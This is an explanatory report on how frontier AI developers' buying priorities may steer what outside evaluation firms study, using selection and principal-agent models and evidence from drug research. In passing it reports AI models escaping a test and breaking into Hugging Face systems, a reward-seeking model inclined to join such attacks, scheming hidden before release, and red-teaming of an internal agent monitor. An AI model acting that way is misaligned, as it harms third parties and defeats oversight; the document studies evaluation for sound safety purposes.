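# How AI developers' buying priorities shape what evaluation firms study

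## Who tests frontier AI models, who pays, and what is bought

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. They test their models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, usually before release, and report the results in a document published with each model, called a system card. Developers do most of this testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a mapping of 519 evaluations from 75 public system cards, puts the internal share at 68%. Outsiders do part of the rest. Any outside body that tests a developer's models, paid or unpaid, is a third-party evaluator, and one that sells tests or risk assessments to developers is an evaluation vendor.

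*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small number of specialised private evaluators and a few government agencies, all of which depend on company goodwill. Developers are also few, and each alone decides who may examine its unreleased models. The testing priorities of a few companies could therefore shape what evaluators learn to test and leave other questions about AI unstudied.

### Capability tests and propensity tests

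An evaluation puts a model through chosen tasks or situations and scores what it does. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. For example, the Time Horizon suite from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, consists of software tasks, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person would need. The score is the length of task at which a model succeeds about half the time. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the finished model, a "railfree" version without the usual restrictions, the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) and a setup guide for OpenAI's Codex harness. A harness is the software that provides a model's tools, memory, prompts and retry rules during a test. A model in a poorly designed harness will fail at tasks it could otherwise do. According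 to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots.

A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. In 2026 OpenAI models got out of an internal test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A simulation of that attack later served as a propensity test of whether a different model would take part if given the chance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reward-seeking Anthropic model nicknamed Hacker-Opus showed a strong tendency to do so. Anthropic's own automated alignment evaluations had not detected severe misalignment in the model, so detecting the problem depended heavily on which test was run.

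A model need only show a capability once to prove it has it. Tendencies are harder to establish, because the hoped-for finding is usually that a model never does something. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it asks whether models ever attempt to subvert the mechanisms meant to align and control them or their successors. Apollo argues that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence: training did not reward subversion, strong tests find no propensity for it, no model attempted it in internal use, and subversive reasoning would be detected if it occurred. An outsider with ordinary access to the finished model can run tests but cannot inspect the training or monitor internal use. Charnock and colleagues add that scheming can grow during training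 and then become hidden before release.

This explains the recent interest in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. METR piloted the arrangement in March 2026, when one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access.

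### The evaluators

Most outside evaluators specialise in one or two threat domains, which are types of feared harm such as biological weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. OpenAI's response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, shows how evaluators divided the testing of its o3 model in 2025. METR measured general autonomous capabilities and reward hacking, which is scoring well by exploiting flaws in a task. Pattern Labs tested cyberattack capabilities, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and strategic deception. The American government's institute tested cyber and biological capabilities, and its British counterpart tested those as well as chemistry, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards.

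The field's nonprofits include METR, SecureBio and Transluce. SecureBio works on biological risk and developed the Virology Capabilities Test. Transluce studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and builds tools for analysing what AI agents have done. Among for-profit firms, Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) specialises in cyberattack, and Goodfire in interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. Apollo Research evaluates models for scheming and also offers developers a monitoring product called Watcher.

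Consultancies have started evaluating models more recently. Accenture, a general business consultancy, is now one of Anthropic's evaluators, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the partnership as a full-service evaluation practice. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that it had sometimes paid private consultants. The main government bodies are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. They test across several domains and do not depend on developers' fees, though they too need developers to provide unreleased models.

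### How a safety framework creates a need for tests

Much of the demand for testing starts with safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers name dangerous capabilities and set out what must happen when a model reaches them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes the usual procedure as two stages. The developer first tests whether a model has crossed a threshold, for instance by giving substantial help with building a chemical or biological weapon. If it has, the developer must add safeguards, then test whether they work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to its system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology and deployed it with the corresponding safeguards, but judged that it did not reach "High" in AI self-improvement.

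Each new model therefore has to be tested for every capability on the list, and a model that crosses a threshold needs further tests of its safeguards. The framework does not require tests before release for a danger it leaves out, though somebody may still study it.

Developers largely decide whether outsiders get any of this work. Charnock and colleagues quote clauses in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". These clauses commit the developers to little. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, xAI said it had commissioned no external testing of its model before release. Firmer demands are beginning to come from law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to have qualified independent evaluators carry out model evaluations,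 and an Illinois statute will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028.

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments by the function they serve for the developer: confirmation, robustness, and supplementation. Who chooses the question an assessment addresses also varies by function.

In confirmation, the developer chooses the question and the method before the outside assessor arrives. The assessor re-runs the developer's tests, reviews their design, or checks whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. A biologist, for example, might ask whether questions about laboratory protocols test the step that stops most people from making a weapon. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. It then asked outsiders to criticise that work rather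 than repeat it. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that their comments changed the final procedure. It also published reasons for the recommendations it did not adopt. Outsiders in this role can improve a test a great deal, but they are badly placed to replace it with a test of something else.

Robustness work gives evaluators more freedom because they bring their own methods. The Forum cites METR's task suites for autonomous AI research and Apollo Research's techniques for detecting scheming. It also includes adversarial testing, which overlaps with red teaming, the practice of attacking a model or its safeguards to find failures. The evaluator chooses the precise question, but usually within an area the developer has opened to testing. OpenAI describes its version as open-ended testing in which outside teams assess "a particular frontier capability".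 The choice of evaluator also partly determines what is studied. A developer that invites Apollo Research is more or less requesting a study of scheming, even if Apollo is free to design it.

Supplementation fills a gap in the developer's own testing, so the developer chooses the question and hires experts to answer it. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could bring a motivated novice close to competence. It invited a panel of specialists to try biological scenarios of their own on a version of the model that would answer any request. The specialists scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

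The tests developers ask for can also differ from the ones they use. Stated demand is what they say they want tested. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Revealed demand is what developers are known to have paid for or used, such as the outside assessments of GPT-5, which covered long-running autonomy, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. A public call takes little effort to write, so the record of completed work is usually the better guide to priorities, although it leaves out confidential work.

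### Fees, credits, grants and access

In the simplest arrangement, the developer pays the evaluator a fee, but some of the others are purchases only in a loose sense. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, as direct payment, credits for using its models, or both, and some decline it. Credits help because running long tests on a frontier model is expensive, but they can't be used to pay salaries.

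METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies apart from "significant free tokens". It lists its funding sources as donations from foundations and individuals, support from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. METR also calls independent funding crucial to pursuing the most promising research directions. That remark appears beside an appeal for donations, which weakens it slightly as evidence, but it comes from an evaluator and concerns the choice of research as well as its accuracy.

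The remaining form is access without payment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes one such agreement. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's internal alignment evaluations. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. Transluce can request more access during the review, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publicly report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

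OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A foundation can replace the fee for such work with a grant, but it cannot provide access to an unreleased model. An evaluator that the developer does not pay may therefore still have a buyer, in the sense that the developer's priorities decide what it can examine.

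### Influence on results, on publication and on questions

The most common worry about paid evaluators is that they will go easy on the customer. Kalkar and colleagues, who work for evaluation organisations, compare this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could take its securities to another. The usual safeguard is to keep payment independent of the findings. OpenAI says it does this. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, demands it, along with full editorial control and no other significant business with the developer.

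A developer can also control what the public learns about an evaluator's findings without changing the findings themselves. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and their agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models.

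Developers can influence which questions evaluators study without pressuring or censoring them. A virology test can be rigorous and its results published in full without showing whether the model deceives its users. If developers order virology tests year after year, evaluators will hire virologists. Kalkar and colleagues list "what gets assessed" first among the things frontier companies largely control, ahead of who tests, who pays and what is made public. The usual safeguards barely address this influence. The AI Evaluator Forum comes closest in its letter, which includes a request that developers embed several organisations across "a range of priority risk areas", but it doesn't specify who decides which areas have priority. The subject here is this influence on questions, and the other two kinds of influence matter only where they affect it. For instance, an evaluator might avoid a topic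 because it expects never to publish the answer.

The claim to test is that developers' demand for particular threat domains, test formats and delivery times leads evaluators to hire and specialise accordingly, and that some alignment questions become undone science as a result, meaning research that some group has identified as needed but that stays unfunded or unfinished. Several other explanations fit the same pattern. Evaluators may have influenced developers instead. METR prototyped the idea of tying safeguards to measured capabilities, and many developers then adopted policies built on it, which helped to create the demand METR now serves. The two sides may simply share beliefs about what is dangerous. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard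 AI as a leading threat to humanity. Some questions may lack studies because nobody yet knows how to test them, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found plenty of doubt about the state of the science. Other funders may also shape what evaluators study, since *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the money behind evaluations to a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources. If shared beliefs explain the pattern, evaluators funded by grants should study much the same risks as those funded by fees, whereas the two groups' choices should diverge if developers' money explains it. This comparison is imperfect because grant-funded evaluators also need developers' permission.

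## Formal models of how buyers redirect research without changing any result

Economists and philosophers of science have built models in which a paying customer shifts the work of a whole field while every researcher stays honest. Two of these models fit the market for AI evaluations fairly well, and simple arithmetic about fixed costs adds a third mechanism. Together, the models and the arithmetic show what conditions this redirection would need and what traces it should leave, but they cannot establish that developers have redirected evaluators.

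Neither of the two models was designed for AI evaluation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) does simulate the evaluation market, with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, several funders and 51 groups of consumers. In its main runs, however, the evaluator introduces benchmarks in a preset order, so buyers cannot affect which ones get written. In another version, the evaluator charges developers for each submission. Market concentration among developers rose slightly across 30 runs with rule-based actors and fell in two runs where language models made the decisions, but neither result is firm. A study of developers who sponsor a benchmark and learn its contents early exists only as a sketch. The older, more general models are more useful for studying the choice of questions.

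### Selection among honest researchers

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) begins with a disagreement among cardiologists in the late 1970s about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, so some researchers judged the drugs by whether the heartbeat became regular, which takes days or weeks to measure. A more cautious group around Bernard Lown at Harvard counted deaths, which takes years and costs far more. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick measure. Those researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on advisory panels, and the quick measure became the default even among scientists who had no company money. In 1989 a randomised trial that counted deaths found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had already killed tens of thousands of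 people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Company money had not changed the researchers' views. Joel Morganroth, a leading enthusiast, recommended the same method before and after he began working with industry. Robert Winkle, another early enthusiast, changed his mind when he noticed potentially deadly side effects, and the companies cancelled his contracts.

The model has twenty simulated researchers who must decide whether a drug or no treatment works better. The drug's true success rate is 45%, and the true rate for giving no treatment is 50%. Because the researchers use different methods, the model gives each one their own success rate for each option, drawn from a normal distribution around the true rate. The variance of that distribution represents the diversity of methods in the field. When the variance is large enough, some researchers have a method that makes the drug look better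 than it is.

Each round then has three steps:

1. Every researcher runs trials of the option they currently believe is better. Some run as few as 50 and others as many as 100.
2. They update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
3. Occasionally (with a probability of 2% per round) a researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives. The newcomer starts with random beliefs but copies an existing researcher's method, and the chance of copying any given person is proportional to the number of trials that person runs.

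The sponsor funds any researcher whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin, and each funded researcher runs extra trials every round. Funded researchers therefore supply more of the evidence and train more of the newcomers, though the funding doesn't change their methods or beliefs.

With a margin of three percentage points, even 20 extra trials per round made the simulated field significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and 100 extra trials reduced the likelihood further. When methods are diverse, some runs fail to settle on the better option even without a sponsor, and the sponsor makes those failures more common. If everyone uses the same method, the effect disappears because the sponsor has nobody to prefer.

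An independent funder can make things worse. Holman and Bruner added a public agency to their model that supports every researcher above a productivity threshold. Since the sponsor's money raises productivity, the agency ends up supporting many of the researchers the sponsor already funds. The agency improves the outcome only if it ignores industry-funded trials when deciding whom to support.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that no real sponsor knows in advance how a scientist's experiments will come out, and they suspected that the earlier result depended on assuming otherwise. In their model of 100 scientists, the sponsor has to learn whom to favour by funding scientists and seeing what they find. To their surprise, the sponsor still disrupted the consensus, and when methods were diverse enough it could move the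 field to the wrong answer. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random weakened the effect considerably.

Both models concern the answer a field accepts to a single question, whereas the worry about AI evaluation is which questions get asked. The objection about the sponsor's knowledge matters less for that worry. Evaluators advertise their specialities, so a developer that wants cyberattack tests can choose a firm without predicting its findings. The developer can also redirect research without wanting to hide anything, since it may pay for virology tests because its safety framework calls for them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) applies the selection argument to technology companies, which also control the data that outside researchers need. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports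 that industry-linked studies lean towards certain topics. Schöppl's *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning* models a harsher kind of steering, in which industry directs scientists to experiments that can be expected to teach them little, whereas a good virology test is at least informative about virology.

Selection can change how much of a field's capacity goes to each question without any group switching questions or altering a finding. Suppose, as an invented example, that a field has ten evaluation groups of equal size. Five study cyberattacks, which developers pay for, and five study a question that no developer pays for. If the funded groups grow by 50% a year and the others stay the same size, cyberattack research has 60% of the field's capacity after one year, 69% after two and 77% after three (16.9 of 21.9 units, where one unit is a group's original size).

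The unfunded question has also lost nothing in absolute terms, since five groups still work on it. Showing that selection leads to neglect therefore requires a further assumption. One possibility is that newcomers join groups in proportion to the groups' size, as in Holman and Bruner's model, in which case 77% of them will learn to test for cyberattack. Another is that a foundation awards grants by output and so repeats the developers' choices. A third is that the supply of capable people is fixed. If the whole field could never employ more than the original ten groups' worth of staff, a 77% share for cyberattack would leave the other question with 2.3 groups' worth instead of five.

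Accurate research on one question can also mislead people about another. O'Connor and Freeborn (2025), in *Industrial Distraction*, consider a harm with two possible causes, such as obesity, which sugary drinks and lack of exercise can both produce. A rational person who knows that obesity has risen, and then learns that inactivity is a powerful cause, should often attribute less of it to drinks. Coca-Cola could therefore benefit from funding sound research on exercise. This part of the theory applies poorly to frontier AI because most evaluations concern harms that have not yet happened, so there is no observed effect to attribute to one cause or another. A reader might still take a long list of passed tests as general reassurance, but the model isn't needed to explain that ordinary mistake.

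### Paying for the part that can be measured

Selection changes which organisations grow, but payment can also change how a single organisation divides its time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) covers this second effect. One of its examples is a school that pays teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers then have a reason to spend less time on curiosity and good writing, which the tests don't measure.

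In the simplest version of their model, a worker (here an evaluator) chooses an amount of effort t₁ for a task the buyer can measure and t₂ for one it cannot. The effort costs the evaluator C(t₁, t₂). The buyer sees t₁ with some random error and pays a rate α for each unit of measured performance, plus a fixed fee. Subscripts on C stand for derivatives, so C₁ is the cost of slightly more measured work, and C₁₂ is the amount by which more of one task raises the cost of doing more of the other. The evaluator does best where

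C₁(t₁, t₂) = α

C₂(t₁, t₂) = 0

Under these first-order conditions, the evaluator adds measured work until the burden of one more unit equals the pay for it. Unmeasured work earns nothing, so the evaluator does it only until more would become a burden. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus because they like it, so t₂ need not be zero.

Now let the buyer raise α. Differentiating both conditions gives

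dt₁/dα = C₂₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

dt₂/dα = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

The model assumes that costs rise ever more steeply (C is strictly convex), so the denominator is positive and measured work always increases. Unmeasured work falls whenever C₁₂ is positive, as it is when the two tasks compete for the same people's time. The fixed fee appears in neither expression.

In an invented example, an evaluator's cost function is C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − t₁ − t₂, where t₁ is measured work and t₂ is unmeasured work. With no bonus, the evaluator does 0.67 units of each. A bonus rate of α = 0.5 on measured work raises it to 1.33 units and cuts unmeasured work to 0.33, so unmeasured work halves even though total effort rises.

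A buyer who values both tasks would take this into account. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best rate for such a buyer is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the buyer of a little more of each task, r is the evaluator's aversion to risk and σ² is the measurement error. The subtracted term in the numerator is the value of the unmeasured work that the bonus drives out. The larger it is, the weaker the bonus should be. If the two tasks are perfect substitutes for the worker's time and the buyer must have some of both, the best bonus is zero. They use this result to explain why contracts for home repairs so rarely reward finishing on time: the owner also wants care and courtesy, and can't measure them.

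But B₂ includes only the unmeasured work's value to the buyer. A school suffers if its pupils can't write, so it has a reason to keep the bonus for test scores low. A developer may lose little if nobody investigates a danger that its safety framework doesn't mention, and it may even prefer not to know. When the unmeasured work mainly benefits the public, B₂ is close to zero for the developer and the correction disappears.

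Evaluators do not normally earn per-unit bonuses, and the better contracts keep payment independent of the findings, but the model still applies if α includes future business. A developer can easily check that a vendor delivered results on a named capability before the release date, and can hire the vendor again if it did. It has no comparable way to check how hard the vendor looked for failures that nobody had listed. The prospect of repeat business can therefore give vendors a strong incentive to favor the named capabilities, even when each contract pays a flat fee.

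The sign of C₁₂ is an empirical question, and it could be negative because paid work on one task sometimes makes another easier. The simulation of the break-in at Hugging Face is a plausible example, since an environment built around a cyberattack also made it possible to test whether a model would choose to take part. Where such overlaps are large, stronger demand for capability tests would increase the study of propensities. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should usually put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another. In AI evaluation, this would mean that vendors run the standard tests and separate organisations do the open-ended work. The two kinds of work would no longer compete for time within each organisation, but somebody would then have to pay for the open-ended work.

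### One test suite, several customers

The third mechanism depends only on how much it costs to build a test compared with reusing it. All the figures here are invented.

An evaluator spends $600,000 building a test suite and sells it to three developers for $300,000 each, with a delivery cost of $50,000 per sale. It earns $900,000 against costs of $750,000, for a profit of $150,000. If the same team had instead spent $600,000 on a study that no developer ordered, with a $500,000 foundation grant, it would have lost $100,000, which is $250,000 worse than the result from the ordered work.

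When the developers release their next models, the evaluator updates the suite for $200,000 and sells it to the same three customers, now making a profit of $550,000. A new unordered study has to start from the beginning and again loses $100,000. The advantage of the ordered work has therefore grown to $650,000, although neither the price nor the developers' interest in the subject has changed.

The number of customers matters a great deal:

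| Developers buying | Profit on the first version | Profit on a refresh |
|---|---|---|
| One | −$350,000 | $50,000 |
| Two | −$100,000 | $300,000 |
| Three | $150,000 | $550,000 |

Each sale brings in $250,000 after delivery costs. The evaluator therefore needs three customers to profit from building the suite, but only one to profit from refreshing it. With two customers, a new suite loses exactly as much as the unordered study, so the evaluator would have no financial reason to choose the suite over the study.

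This result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that developers want nearly the same test. If each insisted on its own, a suite would have a single buyer, who would have to pay $650,000 for the evaluator to break even. The second is that the suite remains usable. If new models made the old tasks so easy that the evaluator had to rebuild everything, each refresh would cost another $600,000 and the advantage would stay at $250,000. This second assumption is risky, given how quickly models have exhausted older benchmarks, although a harness or a set of expert contacts may last longer than the tasks. The example also leaves out the tools that a study that no buyer ordered can produce, which can make the next study cheaper.

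### Mission-driven staff and unrestricted grants

In the examples so far, evaluators choose the work that pays best. But many people who test AI models took the job because they worry about AI, and some would turn down a better-paid project to work on the danger they consider most serious. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005) show that an employer has less need for strong financial incentives when its staff share its mission. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, such staff will do more unmeasured work before it becomes a burden.

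Developers' purchases can then lead an organisation to study more unordered questions, not fewer, if it sells standard tests to pay for its own research. The $150,000 profit on the first version of the suite would cover the loss on one unordered study, and the $550,000 from the refresh would cover five. Staff time may be the limit, since the specialists who deliver the suite before a release cannot spend those weeks on other work.

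Besley and Ghatak find that matching staff to a mission also has a drawback, because it can entrench resistance to innovation. An organisation whose members joined to prevent engineered pandemics may keep studying pandemics whatever its customers want, but it may also be slow to take up a new question that has no customer and falls outside its mission.

Unrestricted grants help only in a limited way. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, organisations that assess AI are generally funded by a mixture of philanthropy and company payments. In the multitask model, an unrestricted grant acts like a larger fixed fee, which does not affect how the evaluator divides its effort. An evaluator that takes the grant and keeps all its contracts therefore faces the same α as before. The grant makes a difference when it is large enough for the evaluator to refuse contracts, or to hire people who do no contract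 work. In the test-suite example, a foundation would have to pay $750,000 at first, and $1.15 million once the suite existed, to make the unordered study as profitable as the ordered work.

In the selection model, the independent funder's rule for choosing recipients matters most. The rule has to disregard output that developers paid for, and Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto point out that this requires reliable disclosure of who paid for what. They suggest exploring a lottery among proposals that have passed a quality check. Regulation might also weaken selection. Beyermann, in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, argues that the rules for bringing drugs to market limit industry's influence by narrowing the range of methods it can choose among. This remedy suits disputes about method better than disputes about topic, because a regulator that fixed the list of required AI tests would constrain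 developers but would also decide which questions they pay evaluation firms to study.

### Four predictions

If developers' demand steers evaluators through these mechanisms, four patterns should appear in the record.

If buying priorities shape research, evaluators are likely to concentrate on threat domains that several developers want tested, because a new test suite needs several buyers to cover its cost. A danger that only one developer names would probably attract fewer specialists, even if experts think it just as serious. This prediction is the least useful for telling explanations apart, because evaluators would concentrate on the same domains if they and developers simply agreed about the main dangers.

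**A preference for reusable tests.** Paid evaluators can be expected to favour task suites that they can run again on the next model, and to do fewer one-off investigations than they would if guided only by their concerns. Reuse alone would be weak evidence of buyers' influence, because running the same test on successive models also lets evaluators compare them. Stronger evidence would be that grant-funded groups do more one-off work on the same danger than paid evaluators do.

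The theory predicts a preference for short projects. Developers can easily check and reward results that arrive before a release, and in the selection model quick methods spread because they produce more output per year. Studies that need many months of observation should therefore come mostly from organisations with grants or public money. If paid vendors run long studies about as often as everyone else, this part of the theory is wrong.

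Evaluators should stay in a domain for some time after developers lose interest in it. In the invented example, demand can fall from three customers to one and the refresh still earns $50,000. Newcomers trained in the old methods add to the delay, as does the cost of entry. A rival starting from nothing would have to charge three customers $250,000 each to break even, while the established evaluator could charge as little as about $117,000. Mission-driven staff would also be slow to leave, so persistence alone does not identify the cause. The order of events is better evidence. If demand is responsible, hiring and new test suites should come after developers start buying in a domain. If evaluators are acting on their own convictions, they should often have been working there before the first customer arrived.

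## What sponsors have done to research topics in other fields

Economists and public health researchers have measured for decades how money affects what scientists study, mostly in medicine. The best evidence comes from drug development, where public registries list trials and approvals going back to the 1970s. There is less evidence on the food and alcohol industries. These studies can show that buyers redirect research under some conditions, and roughly how strongly. None concerns AI evaluation, which differs from medicine in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller.

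### What companies choose to fund

In 2018, Alice Fabbri and three colleagues published a scoping review of how companies influence research agendas. Such reviews map existing studies without combining them into a single estimate. The team searched three databases for empirical work in any field and found 36 articles. According to the University of Sydney (2018), where the team worked, 19 of them showed that industry favours research on products, processes or activities that it can sell. In Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*, Fabbri says that medical companies fund work on drugs and devices, and that food companies study single nutrients rather than whole diets. A manufacturer can add a nutrient to a product and advertise it, but has little use for a finding about general eating habits.

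The team concluded that company interests can pull research away from the questions that matter most for public health. Corporations and Health's *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* reports that they asked for more independent funding as well as fuller disclosure. But 19 out of 36 is a count of articles, so it doesn't show how much research changed topic. A company could also pay for studies of its own products without reducing anyone else's work.

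*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes another study by Fabbri, of projects that the food industry sponsored. About 40% of them dealt with lack of exercise as a health risk and 10% with highly processed food, as O'Connor and Freeborn's theory of industrial distraction would predict. These percentages need a comparison group, because researchers without company money might also prefer to study exercise. Fabbri, Chartres and Bero created one in *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* by sorting 121 long-term studies of nutrition and obesity by topic and funder. They could do this because 95% of the studies disclosed their funders. Anyone trying the same with AI evaluations would have less data, since some of the contracts are confidential.

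Researchers disagree about whether industry money skews what universities study. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* cites some analyses that found a bias towards private needs and others that found no significant bias. It criticises both sides for relying on surveys, interviews and case studies, because scientists may not notice what has influenced their choice of topic. The literature on alcohol has the same weakness. Many alcohol researchers think that industry funding alters the agenda, but *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, a review of their opinions, warns that these are views rather than empirical findings. Opinions about whether customers affect an AI evaluator's research agenda, including the evaluator's own, are therefore weak evidence.

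### Research that nobody did

*Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) uses the term "undone science" for neglected research that social movements or civil society groups think is worth doing. The definition requires a group that wants the research because it would otherwise cover every question nobody has pursued. The group need not be right, and may ask for a study that no available method could carry out.

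Research that was never done is hard to measure because it leaves no record. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) illustrates the problem with drugs. A drug may never have been developed because it would have taken too long to test, because it lacked customers, or because there was no workable scientific idea behind it, and its absence doesn't show which. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs either a change in demand unrelated to the science or a list of possible projects that doesn't depend on which ones people chose. Economists have found both for medicines.

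### Ageing customers and new drugs

A good drug creates its own market, so a correlation between sales and innovation doesn't show which caused the other. To separate the two, Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used changes in the age of the American population. As the baby boomers grew older, the market shrank for drugs that young people use and grew for drugs that middle-aged people use, regardless of which new drugs companies developed.

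They sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories and calculated the potential market for each as

M = Σ (u × i)

The sum is over age groups, where i is a group's total income in a given period and u is the share of that income it spends on that category of drug. Acemoglu and Linn took u from surveys in the late 1990s and held it fixed, so that M could change only when the population's ages and incomes changed. They compared M with the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1970 and 2000, including 2,203 that were not generics.

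Acemoglu and Linn estimated that when a drug category's potential market grew by 1%, approvals of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4%, with a standard error of just over one percentage point. Approvals of drugs with entirely new active ingredients rose by a similar amount. People also began to use more of the drugs in the growing categories, which could explain why the response was so large. Acemoglu and Linn estimated that the actual market grew by about 4% for each 1% of potential growth, which would make innovation roughly proportional to sales. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) later found a much weaker response, of about 0.25% for each 1% increase in expected revenue, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

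Acemoglu and Linn also checked whether medical need explained the pattern. When they included the years of life lost to the diseases in each category, this measure had no significant effect on new drugs, and the effect of market size barely changed. The measure of need is crude, since it ignores deaths after 65 and illnesses that don't kill. Federal research funding had no significant effect either.

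The effect on research topics depends on whether a growing market adds research or moves it from elsewhere. When Acemoglu and Linn stopped controlling for the overall rise and fall in approvals from one period to the next, the 4% response dropped to about 0.2%. Other changes over those decades explain part of the drop, but it is consistent with the view that market size affects how companies divide their research much more than how much research they do in total.

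The result has some weaknesses. If categories are weighted equally instead of by spending, the estimate for non-generic drugs falls to 1.8% and is no longer statistically significant. The same happens if antibiotics are left out. Patents, which companies usually file years before approval, showed no significant link to the American market. One explanation Acemoglu and Linn offer is that profit guides the later stages of research more than the early ones. If AI evaluation works the same way, developers' money will have more effect on which finished test suites exist than on the basic research behind them.

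Drugs with new active ingredients seemed to follow the size of the market five years ahead slightly more closely than its current size, which suggests that companies prepared for customers they could see coming. An AI evaluator can do the same, for instance by hiring virologists because it expects safety frameworks to require them. An evaluator that entered a domain before it had customers there may therefore have been acting on a commercial forecast, so its early start is weaker evidence of conviction than it seems.

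### Cancer trials that take too long

The closest parallel to developers' short delivery times comes from cancer research. To win approval for a cancer drug, a company must usually show that patients live longer. That takes a year or two if most of them are close to death, and far longer if most will survive for a decade. Budish and colleagues compare two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A biotechnology company paid for the trial in advanced disease, which followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and took three years in all. The US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the trial in early disease, which followed patients for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years.

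Doctors classify cancers by organ and by how far the disease has spread. This gave Budish and colleagues a list of possible research subjects that didn't depend on what anyone had chosen to study. They matched American survival records with a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011, and found far more trials for the cancers and stages with the shortest survival times.

| Type of trial | Five-year survival of patients | Number of trials |
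|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has returned | Very poor | 17,679 |
| Cancer that has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer still in one place | About 70% | 6,083 |
| Prevention | Not applicable | 523 |

Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a 10-percentage-point higher five-year survival rate was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients did not weaken the relationship.

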